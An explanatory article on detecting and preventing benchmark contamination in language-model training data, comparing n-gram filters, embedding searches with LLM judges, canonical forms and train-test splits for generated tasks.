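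The looser rules let leaks through. A later audit found that 21.3% of the prompts in Aegis-2.0, an English safety benchmark, overlapped with the training data, even though the filter had compared the data with Aegis-2.0. At least 176 of its 1,964 prompts were substantial word-for-word matches. The overlap was 27.1% for a Russian set of prompt-injection attacks (messages that try to override a chatbot's instructions), which the researchers had never put on the filter's list.

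Even a more careful tool can produce mostly false alarms. Vitabile and colleagues searched for SQuAD leaks using Decon, with cut-offs of 60% overlap for answers and 40% for passages, and found 190 false matches and only 17 real leaks. SQuAD's questions are about Wikipedia passages, which probably share much of their wording with documents that explain science. A filter that automatically deleted every matching document would have removed the false matches too.

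One way to decide how much overlap is normal is to measure it between test items known to be different. In *TEV*, Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) generated 1,170 environments for training agents on long computing tasks. They compared the written instructions with those of their planned tests, including three versions of Terminal-Bench and the computing and mathematics tasks from another agent benchmark, Agents' Last Exam. No environment shared a 13-gram, or even an 8-gram, with any test task. Matches appeared only at five words, in phrases such as "not modify files under input".

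They then ran the same code on pairs of different tasks from the same benchmark. All 22 of the Terminal-Bench 3.0 tasks they examined shared a 13-gram with another task in that benchmark, because the tasks end with a common instruction. Shared 8-grams covered up to 42.5% of a task's text. A rule that removed anything with a shared 13-gram would have treated these tasks as copies of one another. The comparison also shows that the code can detect overlap, which makes the zeros for the training data more convincing.

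The researchers also calculated the Jaccard similarity between each test task's vocabulary and that of the closest training task. For the Terminal-Bench versions, this never exceeded 0.18, whereas tasks within Terminal-Bench 3.0 and 4.0 reached 0.37 with one another. The result for Agents' Last Exam was less clear, because one of its tasks had a similarity of 0.38 with a training task, slightly above the maximum of 0.34 between two of its own tasks. The researchers designed the environments to cover the same subjects, so this isn't evidence of a leak, but a manual check should start with that pair. The comparison covered only the instructions, not the data files that come with each task.

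### Why a low removal rate doesn't show that data are clean

Developers often report the share of data that a filter removed, but a small share is little reassurance, partly because benchmarks are tiny compared with training corpora. If each of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions takes up 100 tokens, the whole test is about 132,000 tokens, or 0.0004% of the textbook corpus that Tao and colleagues built. They removed 0.07% of that corpus, which is more than 170 times as much.

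The removal rate also doesn't count the leaks a filter missed. Suppose a filter removes 0.07% of the data, all of it leaked material. If it caught 90% of leaks, it left another 0.008% in the data. If it caught only 10%, because the rest were paraphrases, it left 0.63%, nine times what it removed. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their check can't rule out paraphrased leaks. This matters a great deal for generated data, because the generator is designed to rewrite source material. Their filter flagged 80 source documents that overlapped with U-MATH, a university mathematics benchmark, but no finished books. Perhaps the generator never used those documents, or it reworded them enough to escape a 13-gram search.

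A contamination rate of zero can be a reason to suspect the filter. *Infini-gram*'s filter removed 53,195 documents from C4, a collection of web pages, but none of the 476 million documents in another collection drawn from the same public web crawl. It seems unlikely that only C4 was contaminated. The filter required 80% of a document to match, so differences in how the two collections split or cleaned their pages may explain the result.

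A more informative test is to plant known leaks and count how many the filter finds. Oblakov and colleagues did this for their audit. Test messages that they put back into the training data scored the maximum containment of 1.000, and messages with a fifth of the text cut off scored at least 0.70, so the scan could find both. It could not find translations, however. The Russian set of prompt-injection attacks had a 27.1% overlap, but the scan reported only 0.07% for its English counterpart, which was made from the same 4,417 attacks.

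## How can paraphrased and translated copies be found?

To find paraphrases and translations, a filter has to compare what texts mean. Usually, a low-compute search first finds the training tasks that seem closest to each test item, and then a language model, called an LLM judge, checks whether the two texts in each pair are the same task.

Many developers still use only text matching. In November 2026, *K2-Horizon* reported removing 197,149 matches from 88,625 documents. About 172,000 of the matches were near-exact copies, and the paper acknowledges that its eight-token search can't find paraphrased or translated items.

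### Search, then judge

The search uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector (a long list of numbers). Its developers train it so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The standard measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and near 0 for unrelated vectors. The model has to process each text only once, and comparing two vectors afterwards takes little computation.

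In 2023, Yang and colleagues combined the two stages in a tool called the LLM decontaminator. For each test item, it retrieves the k training items with the highest cosine similarity. It then prompts GPT-4 with each pair to answer "True" if the training item might be a rewording of the test item and "False" if not.

One comparison of detection methods used sets of 200 pairs from three MMLU subjects. Half of the pairs in each set were random, and half matched a test question with a copy, a rewording or a Chinese translation. Each method was scored by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged pairs that are copies) with recall (the share of copies that the method flags) and has a maximum of 1. A search for shared ten-word runs scored 0 on every set of rewordings and translations. An embedding model trained mainly on English scored at least 0.8 on the English rewordings but no more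 than 0.18 on the Chinese translations. A multilingual model did well on the translations but scored only 0.11 on reworded US history questions. The LLM decontaminator scored at least 0.94 on every set.

The researchers then ran the tool on real training sets. In CodeAlpaca, the set of generated programming exercises, it found rewordings of 21 of HumanEval's 164 problems (12.8%). One HumanEval problem is to write a function that adds up the numbers from 1 to n, and CodeAlpaca has the same exercise with a different function name and a loop in the solution. The tool also found 31 HumanEval problems in a small part of The Stack, a collection of public code, and 769 of the 5,000 test problems from the MATH benchmark in a training set called MATHInstruct. Even MATH's own training split had rewordings of 79 test problems. One test problem is to find how many three-digit positive integers are multiples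 of 11, and a training problem is to find how many positive three-digit numbers are divisible by 11.

In at least some of these scans k was 1, so GPT-4 compared each test item with only the closest training item. A later study with a deeper search suggests that this misses many copies.

### The Nemotron 3.5 pipeline

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, the October 2026 report on Nvidia's open models, describes a much more developed version. The developers checked their post-training data against 30 benchmarks, in four steps:

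1. **Normalisation.** The program reduces each training sample to its problem statement, since that is where a test question could appear. It also strips out template text that recurs across a dataset.
2. **Candidate retrieval.** It compares the sample with every benchmark question in two ways. Verbatim overlap is the share of the question's 8-grams and 13-grams that occur in the sample. For semantic overlap, the program cuts both texts into overlapping windows of 512 bytes, embeds them, and takes the highest cosine similarity between any window of one and any window of the other. For each question it keeps the 20 samples with the best combined score, plus the top two on each measure.
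3. **Verification.** Pairs with a semantic overlap of at least 0.75 or a verbatim overlap of at least 0.5 go to the judge, Claude Opus 4.6.
4. **Removal.** The program deletes a sample if the judge finds it severely contaminated with respect to any question.

Verbatim overlap can detect a question inside a long document, but it misses any rewording. Semantic overlap detects rewordings, but it is also affected by style, so two unrelated questions in the same exam format can score as similar. For long texts, it helps to embed shorter windows separately, because an embedding of a whole agent task might hardly reflect one copied paragraph.

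The judge chooses one of six labels. Four of them count as contamination:

- a direct copy, with at most minor edits;
- a paraphrase of the same specific problem;
- answer leakage, where solving the training problem yields the benchmark's answer, for example because the test question is one step of it;
- method leakage, where the same method solves both problems and they differ only in surface details or numbers.

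The other two labels are "style overlap", for texts that share only a topic or format, and "no contamination". The judge separately rates severity, meaning how unfair an advantage the sample would give, from 0 to 4. A sample is removed only if it has one of the four contaminating labels and a severity of at least 3.

Nobody knows the true number of leaks in a real dataset, so the developers planted their own. They altered every question from Terminal-Bench 2.1 and GPQA Diamond in 13 ways, at up to four strengths. Some changes were mechanical, such as adding typing errors or cutting the text short. For others, a language model paraphrased the question, translated it or restated it more abstractly. They used a different model from the judge for this, so that the judge couldn't recognise its own writing. They also mixed in questions from another benchmark in the same field, which should not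 be flagged.

The judge caught 87.5% of the altered Terminal-Bench questions and 79.1% of the GPQA ones, with one false alarm among 12,763 unrelated questions. On Terminal-Bench, verbatim overlap alone caught 26.3% and semantic overlap alone caught 61.2%, at cut-offs that gave no false alarms. The next table shows the share that at least one of the three methods caught, averaged over the strengths.

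| Change to the test question | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None, or hidden among other questions | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrase | 97.2% | 93.2% |
| Translation | 94.7% | 79.4% |
| Only the beginning kept | 90.2% | 68.8% |
| More abstract restatement | 73.6% | 65.0% |
| Words left out | 67.1% | 55.3% |

Nearly all of the successes with translations came from the judge. The lower rows are less worrying than they look, because a question with most of its words missing may no longer identify the original, yet the developers still counted a failure to match it as a miss. The results could still overstate how well the pipeline works on real data. The numbers imply 49 versions of each question, whereas the settings for real data keep at most 24 candidates per question, so the developers presumably lifted that limit for the test. On real data, a leaked sample that doesn't make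 the shortlist never reaches the judge and stays in the training set.

The removed 0.09% of the data consisted of 14,793 worked examples for supervised training and 5,878 reinforcement learning tasks. They matched 1,808 questions from 22 of the 30 benchmarks. Of those questions, 1,254 came from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The pipeline also found matches for a quarter of the competition mathematics problems in MATH-500 and for about 15% of IFBench, which tests whether models follow instructions. The eight benchmarks without matches were mostly recent ones for agents or experts.

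Any text search would have missed several of the removed samples. Some MATH-500 problems appeared in Chinese, and a few of those asked for a quantity derived from the original answer, such as the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. Questions from Humanity's Last Exam appeared inside longer problems that produce the benchmark's answer as an intermediate step. Terminal-Bench tasks were copied more crudely, appearing almost word for word in reinforcement learning prompts, after some setup instructions and with different file paths.

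### How common are semantic duplicates?

Nvidia's developers were cleaning their own data, while Spiesberger and colleagues searched the training data of Olmo 3 to see how much test material a fairly careful developer had left in. They searched a 1% sample of the pretraining data and all of the data for later training, about 260 gigabytes of text in total. They used llama-embed-nemotron-8B, an embedding model that ranked second on a public leaderboard at the time, and embedding the text took about two days on eight H100 processors.

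The researchers focused on two programming benchmarks: MBPP, a set of short Python exercises that a beginner could solve, and CodeForces, a set of problems from programming competitions. From each of five training datasets, they took either the 100 texts closest to each problem or a random 100 from the closest 0.1%. Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each text was a semantic duplicate of the problem, and Gemini 3 Pro rechecked the pairs that Flash had flagged.

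The researchers labelled 190 pairs by hand to measure the first judge's errors. The judge accepted at least 96% of the pairs they considered equivalent or nearly identical, and wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates. It did worse when the test problem was a special case of the training problem, missing 30.4% of such pairs for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP. These errors mostly lower the estimates.

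Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate, and so did 75.9% of the CodeForces problems. If the researchers had checked only the closest text to each problem, as Yang and colleagues did in some of their scans, they would have found duplicates for just 28.4% of the CodeForces problems. For MuSR, by contrast, a benchmark that includes long murder mysteries, the highest cosine similarity was around 0.4, and a manual check found nothing resembling the test stories.

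They then applied other developers' published filters to the duplicate pairs they had confirmed. On CodeForces, OpenAI's search for 50-character pieces, used for GPT-4, removed 6.5% of the pairs. The 13-gram rule from GPT-3 removed 6.1%, Olmo 3's filter removed 5.8%, and Anthropic's filters for Claude Opus 4.5 removed 0.8%. On MBPP, every filter removed less than 0.3%. All the methods together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs.

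Olmo 3's figure makes its filter look slightly worse than it is. The developers had already run the filter on part of this data, which removed some of the pairs it could catch before the search began. That can't explain the results for the other filters, or for MBPP, where the training code usually has different names, comments and structure from the test solution.

The 75.9% figure also depends on a broad definition of a duplicate. The researchers classified 1,150 confirmed CodeForces pairs and found that 63.2% were different problems that the same algorithm solves. Another 15.3% were nearly word-for-word restatements, 9.9% were paraphrases in the same language, and only 1.6% were in another natural language. For MBPP, 42.9% of the pairs were different problems with the same algorithm and 19.3% were paraphrases. A narrower definition would lower the CodeForces figure, but a text search would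 probably still badly underestimate it.

### Why both stages are needed

A good judge might seem to make the search unnecessary, but duplicates are so rare that even a small error rate can swamp them. Spiesberger and colleagues found that about 40% of the closest 0.1% of texts were duplicates of a given MBPP problem. That makes 4 in 10,000 of all texts, if none lie further away. Let p be the share of texts that are duplicates, r the judge's recall and f the share of non-duplicates that it wrongly flags. The share of its flags that are right is:

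precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

Suppose the judge has a recall of 90% and wrongly flags 5.5% of non-duplicates. If it checks 10,000 texts, four of which are duplicates, it will flag an average of 3.6 duplicates and about 550 non-duplicates, so fewer than 1% of its flags will be correct.

Now suppose the same judge, with the same error rates, reads only the closest 0.1% of texts. Of every 1,000 texts it reads, 400 are duplicates and 600 are not. It flags 360 of the duplicates and 33 of the non-duplicates, so about 92% of its flags are correct.

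This also explains why a test like Yang and colleagues' can make a method look better than it will be in use. Half of their pairs were real copies, while almost none are in a training set.

The calculation probably underestimates judges' accuracy in one respect. The 5.5% comes from texts the search had already picked out as similar, which are the hardest to reject. Nvidia's judge raised one false alarm in 12,763 unrelated questions. At that false-alarm rate and 90% recall, about 82% of its flags would be correct even if it checked every text.

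Having the judge check every pair would still cost too much. The percentages Nvidia's developers reported imply that they had about 23 million training samples and 30,000 benchmark questions, or roughly 700 billion pairs. About 3% of the pairs that reached the judge were severe cases, so the judge must have checked around 700,000 pairs or more. The search therefore reduced the number of pairs the judge had to check by a factor of up to a million.

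### Can a similarity threshold replace the judge?

Some developers use only the first stage and delete everything above a fixed cosine similarity. In *From Amateur to Master*, Neema, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) generated textbooks and exercises for the MMLU subjects in which their small model lagged furthest behind its teacher, then removed any generated text with a cosine similarity above 0.9 to MMLU content. This method takes little compute and is easy to repeat, but it works only if similarity separates copies from other texts on the same subject.

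In the Olmo 3 data, similarity scores only roughly separate duplicates from other pairs. Spiesberger and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of pairs with a similarity below about 0.35 were duplicates. The rate climbed steeply between 0.4 and 0.7 and reached 60–85% above 0.8. A cut-off of 0.8 would therefore delete a fair number of texts that aren't duplicates and keep many duplicates with lower scores. Apart from exact copies, most of the close matches for ZebraLogic were much easier puzzles of the same type.

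The right threshold also varies by subject. Yang and colleagues compared questions within MMLU subjects and found that a threshold of 0.8 might work for abstract algebra but would miss reworded sociology questions. A threshold of 0.4 would flag many algebra questions that share only their subject.

*What Should We Remove?* (Xin, 2026) provides the most direct test. It covers six benchmarks and 16 open mathematics datasets for reinforcement learning, which contain about 1.67 million problems. Two reviewers labelled 594 pairs without seeing similarity scores or each other's labels. They agreed on 89.4%, and a further review settled the rest. The precision and recall in the table come from three datasets that Xin held out for the final test. The last column covers all 16 datasets.

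| Rule for removing a problem | Precision | Recall among candidates | Problems removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 100% | 7% | 82 |
| Exact match or heavily shared wording | 70% | 30% | 1,021 |
| The same, or cosine of at least 0.80 | 16% | 99% | 16,067 |
| The same, or cosine of at least 0.90 | 67% | 88% | 2,720 |
| The same, or cosine of at least 0.95 | 82% | 63% | 1,491 |
| Exact match, or the judge's decision | 98% | 98% | 1,314 |

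Only the rule with the judge reached 90% on both measures; none of the thresholds did. It removed fewer than a tenth as many problems as the loosest threshold, and it used strict similarity rules for pairs that hadn't been judged. Xin also checked 80 training problems against every test item that the search had linked to them. A threshold of 0.80 would have removed 59 of these problems, 52 of them by mistake.

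A threshold tuned on one collection may not work well on another. At 0.90, precision was 67% on the three held-back datasets but only 22% on the others. The judge's rule was steadier, although its precision on those other datasets drops to 81% if every case that the reviewers found uncertain counts as an error. As with every two-stage method, the recall figures include only leaks that the search proposed, and nobody reviewed the rest.

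Most of the pairs above 0.8 were duplicates in one study, while most removals at 0.8 were wrong in the other. The studies used different embedding models, and a cosine of 0.8 from one model doesn't mean the same as 0.8 from another. One searched mainly code and the other mathematics, where many problems follow the same few patterns. They also used different definitions of a duplicate. A threshold copied from another paper is therefore close to a guess, and it seems better to use a loose threshold to fill the shortlist and let a judge decide which pairs are duplicates.

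### Soft matching for very large collections

Embedding 260 gigabytes is feasible, but pretraining data can be many times larger. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that searches 1.4 trillion tokens of web text and answers most queries in under 0.3 seconds. The tool assigns a vector to each word rather than to each passage, and finds runs of text that differ from the query by a few substituted, added or missing words.

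The main difficulty is that each word in a query multiplies the number of possible variations. For the query "olympics gold medal", the tool first lists words similar to "olympics" and discards any that don't occur in the collection. It extends the rest with words similar to "gold", discards the combinations that never occur, and then does the same for "medal". Most word combinations never appear in real text, so the list stays short.

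The researchers used soft matching to check 2,564 questions from seven benchmarks. They took every ten-token run in each question and flagged the question if at least 80% of its runs had a close match in the web text. Exact matching flagged 338 questions, and soft matching added 36. The researchers read all 36 and judged 29 to be real leaks. In 18 of those the wording differed slightly, sometimes only by a comma, and in 11 the numbers had changed.

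That gain is modest compared with what an embedding search finds, because the tool still follows the original word by word. It can't match "U.S." with "United States". It might catch the light edit of the question about Janet's ducks, but it would almost certainly miss the version about a farmer's daily takings, which puts everything in a different order. Soft matching is most useful as a better n-gram search for collections that are too big to embed.

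### When is a duplicate a leak?

A judge needs a definition of a copy, and researchers haven't agreed on one. They disagree most clearly about problems that differ only in their numbers. Yang and colleagues found a GSM8K test question about the ages of Emil's relatives and a training question about Diane's with the same structure but different names and numbers. They left open whether this is contamination. Yoneda and colleagues count such pairs as leaks. Nvidia's judge can label them "method leakage" and have them removed. Xin's study counts removing one as an error, so some of the 52 removals it classed as mistaken might be correct under Nvidia's labels. Precision figures from different papers can't be compared without checking how each paper treats such pairs.

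A more basic objection to the MBPP results is that the benchmark asks for common functions, such as ones that flatten a nested list, find the volume of a sphere or sort a dictionary by its values. Any decent introduction to programming covers these tasks, so you would expect a large collection of code to contain them. Calling them leaks suggests that developers should remove them, which would mean removing ordinary teaching material. The match for the sphere problem is a single line of code that would give the wrong answer in C, because C rounds 4/3 down to 1 when both numbers are integers.

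The objection is even stronger for pairs that share only an algorithm. One MBPP problem asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any substring of a binary string. Its "duplicate" asks for the largest sum of any run of consecutive numbers in a list. The same method solves both, but recognizing this is arguably part of what the problem tests.

Spiesberger and colleagues can answer that the problem is how people interpret the score, regardless of why the material is in the training data. If every test item has a counterpart in the training data, the score can't measure how well the model does on unfamiliar tasks. They also found that training on duplicates can raise a benchmark's score without a matching gain on related tests. MBPP was an exception, since training on its duplicates also improved results on HumanEval, as one would expect from useful teaching material.

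The objection and the reply both seem partly right, so a developer should probably keep the list-flattening exercises but stop presenting MBPP as a test of unseen problems. Paraphrases of questions from Humanity's Last Exam are safer to delete, because hardly anyone would write those questions independently and a model loses little without them. Nvidia's separate severity rating lets the judge make this distinction, since it can mark two tasks as the same and still rate the training sample as harmless to keep.

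## How can program-generated tasks be kept separate from test tasks?

When a program generates the tasks, its developer can build the separation into the generator instead of searching the finished text for copies. Text matching works poorly because even different tasks from the same generator share most of their wording.

Take a 3×3 board that the solver must fill so that every row and every column contains each of three colours once. The test puzzle uses red, blue and green, and a generator has produced two other puzzles:

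| | Test puzzle | Generated puzzle A | Generated puzzle B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | red, blue, blank | red, blue, blank | blank, blank, yellow |
| Row 2 | blank, blank, blank | blank, blank, blank | blank, blank, purple |
| Row 3 | blank, blank, red | blank, blank, blue | yellow, blank, blank |

Puzzle A differs from the test puzzle by one word, but six of the nine cells in its solution are different. Puzzle B shares no colours with the test puzzle, but it is the same puzzle rotated a quarter turn clockwise, with yellow in place of red, purple in place of blue, and white as the third colour. Anyone who knows one solution can therefore write down the other without solving anything. A filter that looks for shared words will tend to remove A and keep B, when it should keep A and remove B.

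### Canonical forms

A canonical form is a standard version to which a program reduces all equivalent variants of a task before comparing them. For these boards, the program could work like this:

1. It turns and mirrors the board in every possible way, which gives eight versions.
2. It reads each version from left to right and top to bottom, writing 0 for a blank, 1 for the first colour it meets, 2 for the second and 3 for the third.
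3. It keeps the smallest of the eight codes and hashes it.

The test puzzle as printed gives the code 120000001. Flipping it from top to bottom gives 001000120, the smallest code among its eight versions. Puzzle B, whose code is 001002100, is the test puzzle turned a quarter clockwise, so it has the same eight versions and the same smallest code. The hashes match, and the program rejects puzzle B. Puzzle A's smallest code is 001000210, which doesn't match, so the program keeps it.

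This only works if the developer has thought of every equivalence. In this puzzle the rule treats all rows alike, so swapping two rows doesn't change the puzzle either. If a generator swaps the second and third rows of the test puzzle, the program computes 000001120 and lets the copy through. Including too many equivalences is also a mistake. If a puzzle's pieces fall, turning the board on its side makes a different puzzle.

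### Comparing programs by what they do

In some benchmarks, a model must write a program or infer a rule that a program can express. Many different programs can compute the same function. *DeepCoder* (Balog, Gaunt and colleagues, 2016) uses a small programming language for manipulating lists of numbers. In that language, a program that sorts a list and takes the first element always gives the same result as one that takes the minimum, even though the two share no commands.

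No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent, so researchers run them on chosen inputs and compare the outputs. Balog and colleagues trained a neural network to predict which functions a hidden program used from examples of its inputs and outputs. They made sure that each of their 500 test programs behaved differently from every training program on at least one input. When they tested programs of several lengths, the test programs also had to behave differently from all shorter ones. Otherwise a five-step test program might have done the same thing as a two-step training program.

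Two programs compute different functions if their outputs differ on even one input, so agreement on many inputs doesn't prove that they compute the same function. *Agentic Reverse Engineering* (Dong, Qian and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with eight examples of a function that returns the prime factors of a number. A program that factorises numbers fits all eight, but so does a lookup table that lists the eight answers and fails on 9.

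When separating training programs from test programs, wrongly treating two programs as equivalent is the safer error, since it only removes some clean training data. The larger weakness of the *DeepCoder* criterion is that it counts two programs as different if their outputs differ on just one input. "Find the largest number" and "find the largest positive number" give the same answer for every list that contains a positive number, but the criterion would allow one in the training set and the other in the test set.

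Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, used a stricter requirement. They generated training tasks for ARC-AGI, a family of benchmarks in which each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Nguyen and Trinh wrote their rules as small programs, ran each one on a fixed set of inputs and recorded the outputs and errors as its "behaviour signature". A signature has 572 places, but each rule fills only those meant for its type. They accepted a new rule only if its signature differed from that of every accepted rule in at least three places, even after rotated and mirrored versions had been reduced to a canonical form.

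Of 89,600 candidate rules, 35,128 (39%) duplicated another rule's behaviour, though most matched only after a rotation or reflection. No two candidates had the same code structure, so comparing the code would have found none of these duplicates. Nguyen and Trinh call the accepted rules "signature-distinct" instead of distinct. Two programs can have different signatures just because they fail with different errors, which doesn't show that they compute different functions.

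### What each kind of split lets a score claim

A developer who can compare tasks still has to decide what the training and test sets may share. The table lists the common ways to split the tasks, roughly from the weakest separation to the strongest.

| Split | How it works | What a good score can show |
|---|---|---|
| Different random seeds | Training and test runs start the random number generator from different numbers | The model solves tasks from this generator, possibly including some it has trained on |
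| Rejection of matches | The program drops a training task if its canonical form matches a test item's | The model solves instances that it hasn't seen |
| Assignment by hash | The hash of a canonical form puts it permanently in training or test | The same, including for tasks that the developer generates later |
| Separate asset pools | Training and test tasks use different pictures, files or applications | The model doesn't depend on familiar material |
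| Held-out templates or rules | The test uses rules or combinations of rules that never occur in training | The model can apply what it learned to new kinds of task |

Using different seeds for training and test tasks doesn't guarantee that the tasks differ, because two seeds can produce the same puzzle. How often this happens depends on how many different puzzles the generator can make.

Assigning puzzles by hash removes the need for a list of test items. The program could read each puzzle's hash as a number and send the puzzle to the test set if the last two digits are between 00 and 04, and to the training set otherwise. Equivalent puzzles always have the same hash, so the split stays the same across machines and later runs. This method doesn't work for somebody else's finished benchmark, because the rule would assign some of the benchmark's items to the training set. In that case, a developer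 has to reject generated puzzles that match a benchmark item. Neither method keeps similar puzzles apart, because changing one cell produces a new hash.

Unlike the methods above them in the table, separate asset pools stop a model from benefiting because it recognises a photograph. The same layout could still appear in both sets with different photographs, so developers also need to check the instances.

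Holding out rules supports the broadest claim, but the strength of that claim depends on what is new about the test rules. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) uses five splits of *DeepCoder*-style tasks, with 2 million training tasks and 10,000 test tasks. In one split, the training programs have one to four lines and the test programs have five. In another, the training programs always use two groups of functions in the same order, and the test programs use them in reverse order. In a third, a function that carries a running result along a list is used only with subtraction and minimum in training, but with addition, multiplication and maximum in the test. A model could do well on longer programs and still fail when the order changes, so "held-out rules" isn't a sufficient description of a split.

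### Several barriers in one generator

*TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai et al., 2026) combines three of these methods. The benchmark, released in November 2026, consists of 125 interactive puzzles like those that websites use to tell people from bots. Solving them requires spatial reasoning, such as working out how to move a sofa around a corner. Each puzzle is a program that turns a seed into a web page, a checker and a solution. The test uses seeds 36, 43 and 50, which the training data exclude. Training and test puzzles draw on separate pools of photographs, textures and 3D models. The developers also hash each spatial configuration and reject training instances that match a test instance.

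Training a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 55,000 solved instances raised its success rate on the test from 1.6% to 33.1%. The separation between training and test instances is good evidence that the model didn't memorise individual test puzzles. But the same 125 programs produced both sets, so the model had practised on 200 or 500 instances of every kind of puzzle in the test. The paper compares it with Kimi K3, a general-purpose model that solved 32.0%. Unless Kimi K3's developers happened to train it on similar puzzles, it had no such practice, which makes the comparison uneven.

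The model improved on all seven other benchmarks, which is better evidence that it learned something general. It gained 9.9 points on VSI-Bench, which consists of questions about videos of real rooms.

### Generated software tasks

Tasks for agents that operate software rarely have a simple canonical form. The same goal can involve different instructions, file names and methods of checking the result, so developers estimate similarity from several features.

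Xie and Chen (2026), in *ASIL*, trained models to operate 15 applications through structured data instead of screenshots. They produced training tasks by having a language model rewrite the scenario, file names, labels and other details in a catalogue of templates. It didn't see the instructions of the test tasks. To check for overlap with held-out tasks, their program gave each candidate a fingerprint that included:

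- the application, the words of the instruction and its short runs of characters;
- the types of action needed to complete the task;
- the rules that the checker applies;
- literal values, target files, and identifiers of the assets and source.

The program combined four kinds of similarity into a risk score, with weights of 0.36 for wording, 0.18 for runs of characters, 0.28 for structure and 0.18 for meaning. GPT-5.4 then judged the riskiest pairs. Xie and Chen rejected candidates with a risk of at least 0.72, attached a warning to those from 0.55 to 0.72, and accepted the rest. They also rejected some candidates outright, such as those with the same source as a held-out task.

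The language model's judgment made the check much stricter. Without it, the program accepted 978 of 1,024 candidates in one round and rejected none. With it, in a round of the same size, only 60 passed without a warning and 449 failed. The weights help explain why the program accepted so many without the language model. If each similarity runs from 0 to 1, a candidate with exactly the same structure and meaning as a test task but entirely new wording would score 0.28 + 0.18 = 0.46, which is low enough to pass.

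The final pool had 512 training tasks and 128 validation tasks, with maximum risks of 0.690 and 0.650. Only 91 of the training tasks (17.8%) and 19 of the validation tasks (14.8%) passed without a warning. Xie and Chen acknowledge that they haven't fully removed the templates and call the result an "engineering-valid low-leakage source pool", which seems fair. If a model is trained on this pool, its score can show that the model handles new variations on familiar workflows, but it is weak evidence about new kinds of workflow.

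Even if none of the training tasks overlap with the test, a benchmark score also tends to overstate performance when developers use the benchmark to pick the highest-scoring of several models. Xie and Chen saved several versions of each model during training and selected one by its score on their 380-task benchmark.

In *ScaleCUA*, Lv, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated tasks for agents that use a desktop through screenshots. Each task has a checker program that inspects the computer's final state and a record of the environment or earlier task that inspired it. The researchers compared the tasks' content separately from their origin, and they don't treat a task's origin as leakage unless the new task also copies the objective or the checker.

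Lv and colleagues compared 1,049 training tasks with OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop work, and 825 with ScienceBoard, which covers scientific software. None had the same instruction as a test task. Two of the OSWorld training tasks (0.19%) and three of the ScienceBoard ones (0.36%) reached an instruction similarity of 0.90, the cut-off for a near-duplicate. Another comparison found that 22 of the OSWorld training tasks (2.1%) had exactly the same checker as a test task. Lv and colleagues attribute these checker matches to generic checkers that suit many tasks.

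Comparing checkers is useful because a checker defines success however the instruction is worded. The researchers also made a set of ScienceBoard tasks with rewritten instructions and the original checkers, and kept these tasks out of training. Comparing checkers finds such tasks immediately. Exact matching can still easily miss duplicates, since two checkers can test the same thing with different code.

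The cut-off of 0.90 may also be too high. About 95% of the OSWorld training tasks had a similarity of 0.63 or less, so a person could read the remaining 50 or so in an afternoon to check, starting with the pairs in which the test task inspired the training task.

*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) reports an even cleaner result for 1,535 generated command-line tasks. Text searches against 12 groups of benchmarks found no exact matches, and a review of the 190 closest pairs found no contamination. Like Hu and colleagues' n-gram comparison, this one covered only the task descriptions, so it couldn't reveal shared data files or checkers.

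Judging pairs one at a time can miss a gradual chain of rewrites, in which each task resembles the next but the last no longer resembles the first. *Gym-Anything* (2026) describes a way to represent such chains as a graph, with tasks as points. A language model grades the similarity of two tasks from 1 to 8, and the developers draw a line between any two that the model flags as similar. A developer can then put each connected group entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. But a few generic tasks might link most of the collection into one group.

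Developers can also hold out whole applications. In *CUA-Gym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained two models on 16 desktop applications and 94 imitation websites, then tested them on WebArena, whose websites weren't among the 94. The smaller model gained 3.7 points and the larger one 2.0. On OSWorld-Verified, which tests the kind of desktop software used in training, they gained 7.6 and 10.4 points. The benchmarks differ in other ways too, so familiarity with the software may explain only part of the difference, but the WebArena result is the better measure of what carries over to unfamiliar websites.

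### How makers of synthetic ARC tasks handled overlap

ARC-AGI should be a good test case for separation by design, because every task is supposed to require a new rule. The first ARC-AGI benchmark has 400 public training tasks and 400 public evaluation tasks, plus hidden ones. To keep their tasks separate from the test tasks, makers of synthetic tasks have mostly started from the training tasks.

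*Addressing the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus via Procedural Example Generation* (Hodel, 2024) presents one generator for each of the 400 training tasks. The collection, RE-ARC, provides unlimited new examples of known rules. Hodel also loosened restrictions that the rules didn't need. For one puzzle, *ARC-GEN* (2025) points out, the generator varies the number of boxes, their colours and the size of the grid. These variations don't add new rules, so RE-ARC can reveal an evaluation task's rule only if that rule also occurs in the training set.

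The argument is weaker if a language model generates new rules. For *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (2024), Li, Hu and colleagues wrote programs for up to 160 training tasks. Language models from OpenAI then altered and recombined these programs, and the largest resulting collection had 400,000 problems. The researchers' best system, BARC, solved 56.75% of the public evaluation tasks. Li and colleagues argue that training on so many problems isn't cheating because the true training data is the 160 programs. But the new problems also draw on the language models' own training data, which could include evaluation tasks that had been public for years.

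A smaller version of the system solved 36.5% of the public evaluation tasks but only 19% of the private test tasks. Leakage could cause this gap, but so could harder private tasks.

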